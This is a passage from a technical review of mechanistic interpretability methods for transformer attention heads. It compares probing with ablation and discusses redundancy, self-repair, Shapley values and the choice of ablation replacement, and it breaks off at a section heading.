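Equal attention helps because the head output is an average of value vectors. If a head attends equally to 0s and 1s and to nothing else, its output is

$$o = v_0 + f\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

This is a point on the line segment between the value vectors of 0 and 1, and its position depends only on the share of 1s. A probe only needs to put its cut-off at the midpoint. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) used the same idea to prove that a single head with uniform attention, followed by a linear classifier, can decide which of two symbols is in the majority.

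Head 3 doesn't fit the pattern, since it gives a 2 more attention than a 0 and still separates the classes well. To see how this is possible, let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the attention weights of single tokens before the softmax divides them by their total. A probe computes $w\cdot o + b$. Multiplying this by the total, which is positive, leaves its sign unchanged and gives

$$n_0\alpha_0(w\cdot v_0+b) + n_1\alpha_1(w\cdot v_1+b) + n_2\alpha_2(w\cdot v_2+b) + c$$

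where $c$ comes from the start token and the equals sign. Each 0, 1 or 2 thus adds a fixed amount. The probe is right if a 1 adds as much as a 0 subtracts, a 2 adds nothing, and $c$ is close to zero. In a plane, the probe's boundary is a line, and if that line passes through $v_2$, each 2 adds exactly nothing however much attention it gets. So a head with two-dimensional output doesn't have to ignore the 2s.

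A very uneven $w_{01}$ is harder to compensate for. Head 1 puts nearly all its attention on 0s, so almost every output lands on the same point. The constant $c$ also matters more in such a head. It shifts the boundary as if the string had a fixed number of extra 0s or 1s, and that number can be large if a single 1 adds very little. The share of attention on the start token and the equals sign also depends on the rest of the string, although Zsámboki and colleagues treat attention to these tokens as harmless because each occurs exactly once.

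In this model, $w_{01}$ alone separates the good heads from the bad ones. The eight heads with ratios between 0.93 and 6.32 all reach at least 96%. The other eight have ratios that are above 70 or round to zero, and none exceeds 65%.

The researchers also changed a trained model's attention weights directly, leaving the value vectors alone. With attention only on 0s and 1s, all heads, including those that had been at chance, separated the classes almost perfectly as long as $w_{01}$ was between about 0.1 and 10. The researchers then fixed $w_{01}$ at 1 and varied the attention to 2s. Accuracy rose as the 2s got less attention, but average accuracy stayed above 80% even when a 2 got a hundred times as much attention as a 0. These interventions are good evidence that attention determines whether a head separates the classes, but they don't test whether the rest of the model uses the separation.

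Separation accuracy doesn't show that a head learned anything, either. Among 10,000 heads with random, untrained weights, many separated the classes fairly well, and 1.3% did so perfectly. After about 50 epochs of training (passes through the training data), most heads were either very good or very bad at separating the classes.

### Why a good head scores 50% alone

For a head that attends equally to 0s and 1s and ignores everything else, the logit difference with only that head kept is

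$$k + D\,(f - \tfrac12), \qquad D = r\cdot(v_1 - v_0)$$

where $k$ is the logit difference at a tie, including $b_4-b_5$. The head answers every string correctly if $D$ is positive and $k$ is close enough to zero. On the test strings, however, $f-\tfrac12$ is never more than 0.07 in either direction. If $k$ is larger than 7% of $D$, the model gives the same answer to every test string and scores about 50%.

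The long test strings make this problem much worse. Suppose $k$ is $-0.07D$, so that the answer switches from 5 to 4 at $f = 0.57$ instead of 0.5. The head alone would be right about 88% of the time with the numbers of 0s and 1s drawn from 0 to 100, as in training, but only about 50% of the time on the test strings.

A score of 50% therefore shows only that the head and the constants $b_t$ together don't change the answer. The output layer may still read the head. The readout direction could be perpendicular to $v_1-v_0$, but the logits that Zsámboki and colleagues plotted suggest that offsets are the cause. Many heads strongly favour 4 or 5 on every string, while the logits of most still shift with the true answer.

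The scores for pairs fit this explanation. In one of the three models in the appendix, heads 1 and 10 each score 50% alone and 100% together. In another, heads 6 and 11 each score 50% alone and 94% together. If the charts list the models in the same order, head 6 has a separation accuracy of 99% and head 11 only 51%. In that case, a linear readout could get almost no information about the majority from head 11, but head 11 can still supply a constant that brings head 6 closer to balance.

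The same arithmetic explains why perfect accuracy requires all 16 heads. To tell 200 ones and 199 zeros from a tie, the full model's constants have to cancel to within about 0.13% of the combined $D$. Setting any head to zero removes its constant too, which can leave the remaining constants too far from cancelling, even if the head is useless for counting. So a head can be necessary under zero ablation even when its separation accuracy is no better than chance.

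The AUC score isn't affected by offsets, but it uses one logit at a time, while the model's choice depends on $z_4-z_5$. Suppose a head adds 1 to $z_4$ and 2 to $z_5$ whenever there are more 1s, and nothing otherwise. Its AUC for $z_4$ is perfect, but it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A head that adds 1 to both logits in the same cases also has a perfect AUC, but has no effect on the choice.

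A high AUC is also easy to get by chance. When the outputs lie on a line segment, almost any readout direction puts them in the right order or exactly reverses it, so a random direction has about an even chance of an AUC near 1. Taking the better of two independent logits raises that chance to three in four. Computing the AUC of $r\cdot o$, the head's contribution to the difference, would avoid both problems.

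### What mean ablation would be expected to show

A better keep-only test would set the other 15 heads to their averages instead of zero. This would keep their constants in place, as in the three-head example, so the remaining head would no longer have to balance the logits by itself.

Zsámboki and colleagues don't report this test, but we can predict its outcome from the formulas above. A head that separates the classes should score far above 50% if its $D$ is positive, and well below 50% if its $D$ is negative, because it then pushes towards the wrong answer. A head should score near 50% if its output barely depends on the majority or if its readout direction is perpendicular to its separation. The test would therefore distinguish heads that all give 50% under zero ablation.

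Even a good head might not reach its separation accuracy. Suppose the complete model switches answers at $f = 0.501$, which is close enough to 0.5 for a perfect score on the test strings. If the remaining head supplies one eighth of the combined $D$, the same leftover constant moves the switching point to 0.508. The model would then misclassify strings with up to about five more 1s than 0s, and its accuracy would be about 91%.

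The averages would also have to come from strings like those in the test set. 2s make up about a third of the 0s, 1s and 2s in training, but only about 22% in the test set. A head that attends to 2s therefore has different average outputs on the two sets, and using the training average could bring back an offset.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used mean ablation on another small transformer because a head may mainly add a constant. Replacing the first-layer heads' outputs with their averages raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the part of those outputs that varied with the input mattered little in that model.

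### Do the offsets serve the end token?

Zsámboki and colleagues explain the offsets by the model's other task. The logit of 4 or 5 has to be the highest at the equals sign, but the end token's logit has to be the highest after the answer. They found that the order of the three logits is roughly fixed in a typical head, while the balance shifts towards the end token once the model has written its answer. They think the offsets balance the contributions that solve these two tasks.

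This can explain why a head's logits for 4 and 5 are both high or both low compared with the end token's, but not why its logit for 4 is higher than its logit for 5. A constant added to both logits changes them relative to the end token's but cancels in $z_4-z_5$. The end token is also easy to predict. Across five trained models with 80 heads in total, 46% of single heads and half of all pairs of heads predicted it perfectly without the other heads.

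The offsets may have a simpler cause. The training loss depends on the sum of the heads' contributions, so individual heads can be unbalanced as long as the constants cancel. Random initial weights will almost always give a head some offset, and on the test strings even a small one is enough for a score of 50%. Fraknói lists weight decay among the training settings, which discourages large weights but doesn't force each offset to zero.

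Training the same model without the end token would help decide between these explanations. If the offsets between 4 and 5 remained, the end token couldn't be causing them. Zsámboki and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Are the heads an ensemble?

The paper concludes that the heads behave as a "pseudo-ensemble" on the counting task, meaning they all solve the same problem instead of dividing it up. The separation accuracies support this, since a single good head usually has nearly all the information needed and adding a second rarely helps much. The researchers also showed by hand that one head with a one-dimensional output can solve the whole task.

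Heads also showed no sign of helping each other during training. With embeddings of size 2 and one-dimensional heads, 1.7% of heads trained alone separated the classes perfectly, compared with 0.2% of heads trained in groups of 64.

Another piece of evidence is a correlation between the heads' separation accuracies and the accuracy of the whole model. Zsámboki and colleagues averaged the separation accuracies, weighting each head by the length of its readout direction:

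$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert r_i\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert r_j\rVert}\times \text{separation accuracy of head } i$$

This average correlated with model accuracy at 0.72. They take this as a sign that the model works "as a proper ensemble", in which training improves the heads and finds a good way to combine them.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It accounts for about half the variance in model accuracy. The data points are checkpoints from epochs 10 to 100 of only four training runs, which means many come from the same model at slightly different times. If the heads and the full model both improve during training, the two measures will be correlated even if neither improvement causes the other.

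The weights also don't account for direction, so a head with a long readout direction perpendicular to $v_1-v_0$ gets a large weight even though the model doesn't use that head's separation. Weighting each head by the size of its class-dependent push, $\tfrac12|r_i\cdot\Delta\mu_i|$, would avoid this.

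## Why can removing a useful head change nothing?

Nothing in the counting transformer could respond to the loss of a head. In larger models, most heads have many layers after them, and leave-one-out ablation can miss heads that the model uses. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reading of such tests, in which a large drop in the logit difference marks a head as indispensable and a negligible change marks it as dispensable. The rest of the model can manage without a dispensable head, but the intact model may still use it. Other heads may supply the same signal, later components may make up for the loss, or another component may already have been cancelling most of the head's contribution.

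### Several heads supply the same signal

When heads' contributions add up, removing one head lowers the logit difference even if the answer stays right. But if a later component responds only to whether a signal is present, removing one head may change neither the logit difference nor the answer. For example, suppose two heads both carry the information that the subject is plural, and a later MLP gives the same output whether it gets that information from one head or both. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both takes the information away.

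Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found a less extreme case in a small trained model with 8 layers of 16 heads. The model was trained on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which a text states a secret code, continues with other material and then asks for the code. When the model has to answer, four heads in the first layer each put between 14% and 27% of their attention on the code, and the other heads in that layer put at most about 6% there. Xu set different heads to zero after 4,000 training steps.

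| First-layer heads removed | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 |

The four individual drops add up to 0.366, but removing the four heads together lowers accuracy by 0.692. Removing head 3 alone leaves accuracy at 0.831, the same as removing a random set of heads from the same layer. Because the four heads work in parallel, removing one can't change the outputs of the others. Either the four heads together supply more than the later layers need, or the later layers adjust when a head is removed.

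Xu concludes that no single head among the four is sufficient, but showing that would require a keep-only test. The joint result also doesn't show that all four heads matter. Head 3 might not, and removing the other three while leaving it in place would help to find out.

Heads in large models also appear to overlap. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well a linear map can predict one head's queries, keys or values from those of other heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, five other heads explained on average 76% of the variance in a head's keys. Before training, one head typically explained less than 5% of the variance in another's keys, so the model learns this overlap.

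Keys help to determine where a head looks, but the head output is an average of value vectors. Suppose heads $A$ and $B$ have the same attention weights and their value vectors are related by a fixed matrix $C$, so that $v_j^B = C v_j^A$. Then

$$o_i^B = \sum_j A_{ij}\, C v_j^A = C\, o_i^A$$

and a linear probe on $A$ can find everything that one on $B$ can. The study's evidence for this kind of overlap is weaker, since the value matrices of heads in the same layer stayed nearly orthogonal throughout training. Reconstructing values from other heads also did much more harm than reconstructing keys. Even an exact match wouldn't make one head a substitute for the other, because each has its own slice of the output projection and the model may use the two copies differently.

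### Later components make up for the loss

The best-known example of compensation comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes sentences about one person giving something to another. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should complete it with "Mary". On average, the model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's. Three late heads, which the paper calls name movers, attend to the right name and directly raise its logit.

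The researchers removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about other people. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads contributed far more to it than before, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original name movers. The other four resembled them less. Two, for example, attended equally to both names.

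Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers instead of single heads. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed a layer by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the change in what later layers contributed. When they removed a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, which they called the "Hydra effect". At layer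 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They used resample ablation and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect, its own contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, or 60% of the head's contribution.

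On the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most, self-repair occurred for many late heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between heads and tokens that no single percentage describes it well. On some tokens, the repair was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the damage from removing the head.

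### Does something take over, or does something stop interfering?

Self-repair can happen without a backup. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$, so removing the first component lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. By their definition, this is $0.7x$ of self-repair, even though the later component has only stopped subtracting and nothing has replaced the first component's contribution.

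When a later component counteracts an earlier one, ablation fairly measures what the earlier component adds in the end, and its direct effect overstates it. When the later component is a backup, the ablation result is misleading, because the removed head was producing the effect in the intact model. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by comparing the later component's contribution before and after the removal. A backup's contribution goes from about zero to positive, while an interfering component's goes from negative to less negative.

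McGrath and colleagues found that after removals in earlier layers, later attention layers provided much of the compensation, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs subtracting less. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to small sets of neurons that changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens examined. So researchers can't prevent this kind of repair by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

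Some of the apparent repair comes from the final layer normalisation. If removing a head shortens the residual stream, the normalisation's divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so more than half of the 0.5 loss is offset without any later head or MLP changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

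The same formula applies to the logit difference between two answers, and measuring that difference often avoids much of this kind of repair. With a logit difference of 3.56 and otherwise the same numbers, the change is $0.07 - 0.51 = -0.44$.

Recent work suggests that some compensation is a side effect of how layers normally behave. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream when nothing has been removed. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the contribution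 often made the next layer add something in the missing direction, especially in the earlier layers.

How the next layer changes the effect of an ablation depends on the direction of the head's output. If that layer responds to a small change $\Delta$ by adding roughly $\lambda\Delta$, the total change becomes about $(1+\lambda)\Delta$. For pairs of layers that showed this correction, Patrawala and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in the fifty directions where the earlier layer's contribution was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Many of these directions had $\lambda$ near −1, so a change there almost vanishes after one layer. In others, $\lambda$ was near 0.5, and the change grows by about half.

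These measurements don't show how much of any one head's effect disappears this way, because they cover whole layers and MLPs do most of the correcting. The pattern was also absent in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues found backup heads, so ordinary correction between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation. Several heads may be able to do the same task, with the first one to detect that the task is needed doing it and signalling that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, so a later head would do the task instead. In support of this, they found that backup name movers start moving names when given the residual stream that normally reaches the original name movers.

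But they also noticed that some heads with basic functions didn't seem to be repaired, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. Xu's results fit this. In a 124-million-parameter model that scored 16.1% on a pattern-copying test, removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Leave-one-out ablation can work well for heads like these.

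Training also seems to affect how much damage an ablation does. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) trained two models with the same architecture. The first was trained only on its final predictions, while the second was also trained to predict the next token from every intermediate layer. Kerce reports that removing selected heads had 5 to 23 times as much effect in the second model. In a test of capitalisation, for example, the probability of the right answer fell by 11.4 percentage points in the second model and 2.1 in the first.

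The evidence is thin, however. The capitalisation test had eight cases. The 23-fold ratio compares average changes of 1.15 and 0.05 points over 50 cases, and given how much the cases varied, neither average is clearly different from zero. The selected heads may also simply do more in the second model, in which case redundancy need not explain the smaller effects in the first.

### Heads that push against each other

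Wang and colleagues also found two "negative name movers", which attend to names and lower their scores. Removing either head's direct contribution raises the logit difference. The researchers speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for wrong predictions during training.

Leave-one-out ablation can understate a head's effect when a second head opposes the first and responds to it. Suppose one head adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 2. If the second head always subtracts 2, removing the first lowers the score by the full 3. But if it subtracts 2 only when the first has added 3, removing the first lowers the score by just 1, because the second head stops subtracting. Some heads do respond to earlier ones in this way. In copy suppression, a head lowers the score of a token that appears in the prompt and whose score earlier components have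 already raised. Rushing and Nanda note that such heads suppress less when certain earlier heads are missing, which partly explains why removing the name movers has such a small effect.

Removing a group of heads can also hide their individual effects if the heads oppose each other. If one head adds 3 to the logit difference and another independently subtracts 3, removing both leaves it unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it by 3.

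### Removing heads in groups

Researchers can account for redundancy by removing several heads together, but there are so many possible groups that they need another way to choose candidates. Xu's 128-head model has 8,128 pairs of heads and about 10.7 million groups of four. Xu picked the four retrieval heads by tracking how varied each head's outputs became during training, then used ablation to check the choice.

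A good group test includes a control that removes the same number of other heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* used this control in Qwen3-8B, on questions whose answers depend on the meaning of a passage in a long text. Removing the five highest-ranked heads reduced the score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.321. Removing the top 50 reduced it to zero, while removing random heads never took it below 0.358. Some of the 50 may still be unnecessary, and the paper claims only that they matter collectively.

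The group of heads removed together can also be too small to reveal their importance. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after removing the three name movers, the 5% loss would have made all three look nearly irrelevant. They later tested each head in their 26-head circuit after removing other heads that might hide its effect, usually those with the same function. Removing each head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This method takes far fewer tests than removing every possible group, but it requires a good idea of which heads could substitute for each other.

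### Averaging over subsets

The Shapley value avoids choosing one particular group. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff between players. For heads, it averages the effect of adding head $h$ over all subsets of the other heads:

$$\phi_h = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{h\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[M(S\cup\{h\})-M(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ heads, and $M(S)$ is again performance with only the heads in $S$ turned on. Equivalently, one can remove the heads one by one, record the drop in performance when $h$ is removed, and average that drop over all possible orders.

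The next table compares this with leave-one-out ablation for two heads, $A$ and $B$. Performance is the logit difference, which is zero when both heads are removed. A negative loss means that removal improves performance.

| | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | Both | Loss without $A$ | Loss without $B$ | Shapley value of $A$ | Shapley value of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
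| Both active, one is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ active only without $A$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ cancels part of $A$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The Shapley value gives redundant heads the credit that leave-one-out ablation misses. But it can't distinguish a second active copy from a backup, because every subset of heads performs the same in both cases. The backup gets half the credit even though it contributes nothing in the intact model.

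Computing the value exactly for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require evaluating about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Researchers could instead sample random orders, but 200 orders would still take about 29,000 evaluations, each over a whole dataset, while leave-one-out ablation takes 145. Sampling can also miss rare but important combinations. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and the full model, then compared the two. They found only small discrepancies when they chose subsets at random, but a targeted search found subsets for which the gap was as large as 87% of the original logit difference.

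Another problem is that the Shapley value gives equal total weight to every subset size, so about 60% of the weight falls on models that have already lost more than 40% of their heads. Michel and colleagues removed the least important heads first, and their models were still failing by that point. A head's Shapley value can therefore mostly reflect what the head does in a broken model.

### Fitting gates to all heads at once

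Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, replace the search over subsets with an optimisation problem. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. They leave the model's weights unchanged and choose the gates to minimise

$$-\log P(\text{target text}\mid G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

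The first term rewards good predictions. The second pushes all gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and closed when it is negative. They clip $\sigma^{-1}$ to keep the second term from dominating. They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with each sign of $\lambda$. A facilitating head's gate stays open even when $\lambda$ is negative, and an interfering head's gate stays closed even when $\lambda$ is positive. An irrelevant head's gate opens or closes depending on the sign of $\lambda$.

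The method fits only one number per head, which takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Nam and colleagues used it on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of grammar tasks and 26% were facilitating. For mathematical problems, 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating.

When heads are redundant, however, chance can affect which ones are labelled irrelevant. If either of two heads is enough, the pressure to close gates will tend to shut off one and keep the other, and which one is kept can differ from run to run. In each model, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as facilitating for grammar in at least one of ten runs, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation could also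 be noise from the fitting, so the result of a single run is weak evidence for or against a head.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose a probe can predict the label from a head's output, and removing the head changes nothing. The ablation shows only that $M(\text{all}) = M(\text{all except } h)$. This is true if the model ignores the head, but also in both middle rows of the Shapley table, where the intact model uses head $A$. The probe can't distinguish these cases, because its score would be the same in each.

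A null result still carries some information. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so removing one of the most important heads should still have a noticeable effect. By that argument, a head whose removal changes nothing probably doesn't have a large role that no other component can fill. Heads with moderate effects are much easier to miss, and on a narrow task repair can be almost complete, as it was for the name movers.

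The evidence that a head is unused is stronger if removing it still has no effect after its likely substitutes are removed. For Xu's head 3, this would mean removing heads 6, 14 and 15 first. Removing head 3 alone lowered accuracy by 0.012. If removing it after the others lowered accuracy by much more, the 0.012 drop would have badly understated its role.

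## How much does the result depend on how the head is removed?

Xu removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, while Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs with averages. This kind of choice can change a head's measured importance severalfold and change how the heads rank, even for the same model and task. The result also depends on where in the code the researcher makes the replacement and how they measure the damage. A probe's score doesn't depend on any of these choices, so part of its disagreement with ablation comes from the ablation procedure rather than the head.

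### What each replacement deletes and what it adds

Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a head. Deletion is the loss of the information the head supplied about the input. Spoofing is harm caused by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with what other components supply and produce activations that never occurred in training.

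For example, suppose there are two possible answers, equally common, and a last-layer head adds $12 + 4s$ to the logit difference between them, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which answer is right. Everything else adds $-12$, so the total is $4s$ and the model is always right. The last column of the table gives the average loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability of the right answer.

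| Replacement | What it deletes | Damage it can add | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 0.02 |
| Zero | Everything the head adds, including its constant part | Later components lose a constant that was there throughout training | 6.00 |
| Mean | What varies across the dataset | The average may be a vector that the head never produces | 0.69 |
| Resample | The link to the current input | An output from another input can give false information | 2.02 |
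| Optimal | What varies across the dataset | Less than the others, but no constant may be fully neutral | 0.69 |

All four replacements delete the same information about $s$. A model that lost only this information would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69, so any loss above 0.69 is due to spoofing. After zero ablation, the total is $-12$ and the model is almost certain of the same answer on every input. After resample ablation, the head points to the wrong answer half the time. But accuracy is 50% under all four replacements, so measuring only accuracy would show no difference between them.

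Resampling at least uses a vector that the head produced. But Li and Janson point out that a model's components largely determine one another's values, so replacing almost any one value creates a combination the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods produce unnatural activations. These activations can be harmless or misleading, depending on how the rest of the network responds.

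### Optimal ablation

Let $p(x)$ be the intact model's prediction on input $x$, and $p_a(x)$ its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\bigl(p_a(x),\, p(x)\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Li and Janson search for $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

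No replacement that is independent of the current input can do less damage on average than $a^*$. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, and none of those constants does less damage than $a^*$. Since $a^*$ also carries no information about the input, any damage that zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond that of $a^*$ must be due to spoofing.

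Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "John gave a drink to". They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
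| Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, for the median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, so most of what zero ablation measured was spoofing. Of the methods compared, its ranking of the components also agreed least with that of counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson think counterfactual ablation may be the best of the older methods where it is possible, because the original sentence and its counterfactual share nearly all their words. But it isn't a ground truth, since the replacement value still contains information about the original sentence. For many tasks there is also no obvious way to write matching sentences.

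Optimal ablation can make a head look less important than it is, because fitting the constant may bring in mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. But the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a reason for caution, because they can take over when other heads are missing.

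*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the ranking of heads depends on what replaces a head's output. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one, then measured by AUC how well the ranking put the eight backup name movers above the other heads. The AUC was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation, 0.753 with mean ablation, and 0.699 with random values that had the head's usual mean and spread.

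### Is the constant part of the head's job?

A head may be useful even if it adds the same thing on every prompt. Suppose every prompt in a dataset calls for a name, and one head always raises the scores of all names. Zero ablation removes this contribution, while mean ablation keeps it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that the choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for studying how the model decides to answer with a name, and mean ablation for studying how it chooses between names.

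The removal method changes the result in a tiny transformer built to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The model uses one of its connections only for information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy from another input. The connection is therefore necessary when tested by zeroing and irrelevant when tested by resampling, and neither result is a mistake.

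Mean and resample ablation are closer to probing than zero ablation is, because they preserve any constant in a head's output, and a constant doesn't affect a probe's results. Zero ablation removes the constant, so a head can look essential even if the constant is all the model needs from it, as in the counting transformer.

A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows that the result can depend heavily on how the head is removed. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of features, to find a feature that responds to repeated words and phrases. Zeroing one head in the same layer reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which looked like good evidence that this head drives the feature. But replacing the head's output with its average, known as mean ablation, increased the activity by 7%. Mean ablation of any single head in the layer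 changed the activity by no more than about 14%.

One explanation is that the model reacts unpredictably to an output of exactly zero. Another is that the head adds a steady amount to the feature. The average came from the same prompts as the test, all of which contained a repetition. If the head produces a similar signal whenever something is repeated, part of that signal could remain in the average. So the mean ablation result doesn't rule out that the head helps detect repetition. Taking the average over prompts without repetitions would be a better test.

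The experiment covered one layer of one model, and the replacement didn't always matter this much. Removing another head reduced a second feature, related to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods.

A suitable average can also be hard to define when prompts vary widely in length and content, as they do in mathematical reasoning, which *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studied. In a pilot test, mean-ablating either of two groups of five heads lowered the model's score from about 60 to about 50. The study used zero ablation instead, partly because mean ablation barely distinguished the groups. But the two groups may have been about equally important, so a method that separates them more clearly isn't necessarily more accurate.

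### When the replacements agree

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results for groups of important components. When Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation, the accuracy drops from removing whole groups correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation. The average necessity score rose only from 0.56 to 0.59 for groups chosen by one method and from 0.11 to 0.14 for those chosen by another.

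*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for heads alone. Removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school math problems reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. The study otherwise used only zero ablation, so it doesn't show whether mean ablation would have led to the same five heads.

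Both comparisons use task performance, which may fall by the same amount whichever replacement is used, as accuracy did in the example with $12 + 4s$. Li and Janson measured changes in the model's probabilities for one component at a time, which makes spoofing easier to detect. Agreement between replacements on large groups of heads is therefore weak evidence that the replacement doesn't matter for a single head.

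The choice of replacement can matter even more in keep-only tests because they replace most of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for small sets of connections that can complete Python documentation, replacing everything else with activations from altered prompts. When the study switched to mean ablation, the sets from two models scored zero, while one from a third still scored 0.92. The results suggest that the choice of replacement matters more as more connections are removed.

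A high keep-only score can also be misleading. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison group of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did well in several languages when the other heads were zeroed, but removing this group hurt performance much less than removing the heads the study had identified as important. The study suggests that the high scores may reflect redundancy, or that zeroing the other heads removed some that were interfering.

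### Zeroing the wrong numbers

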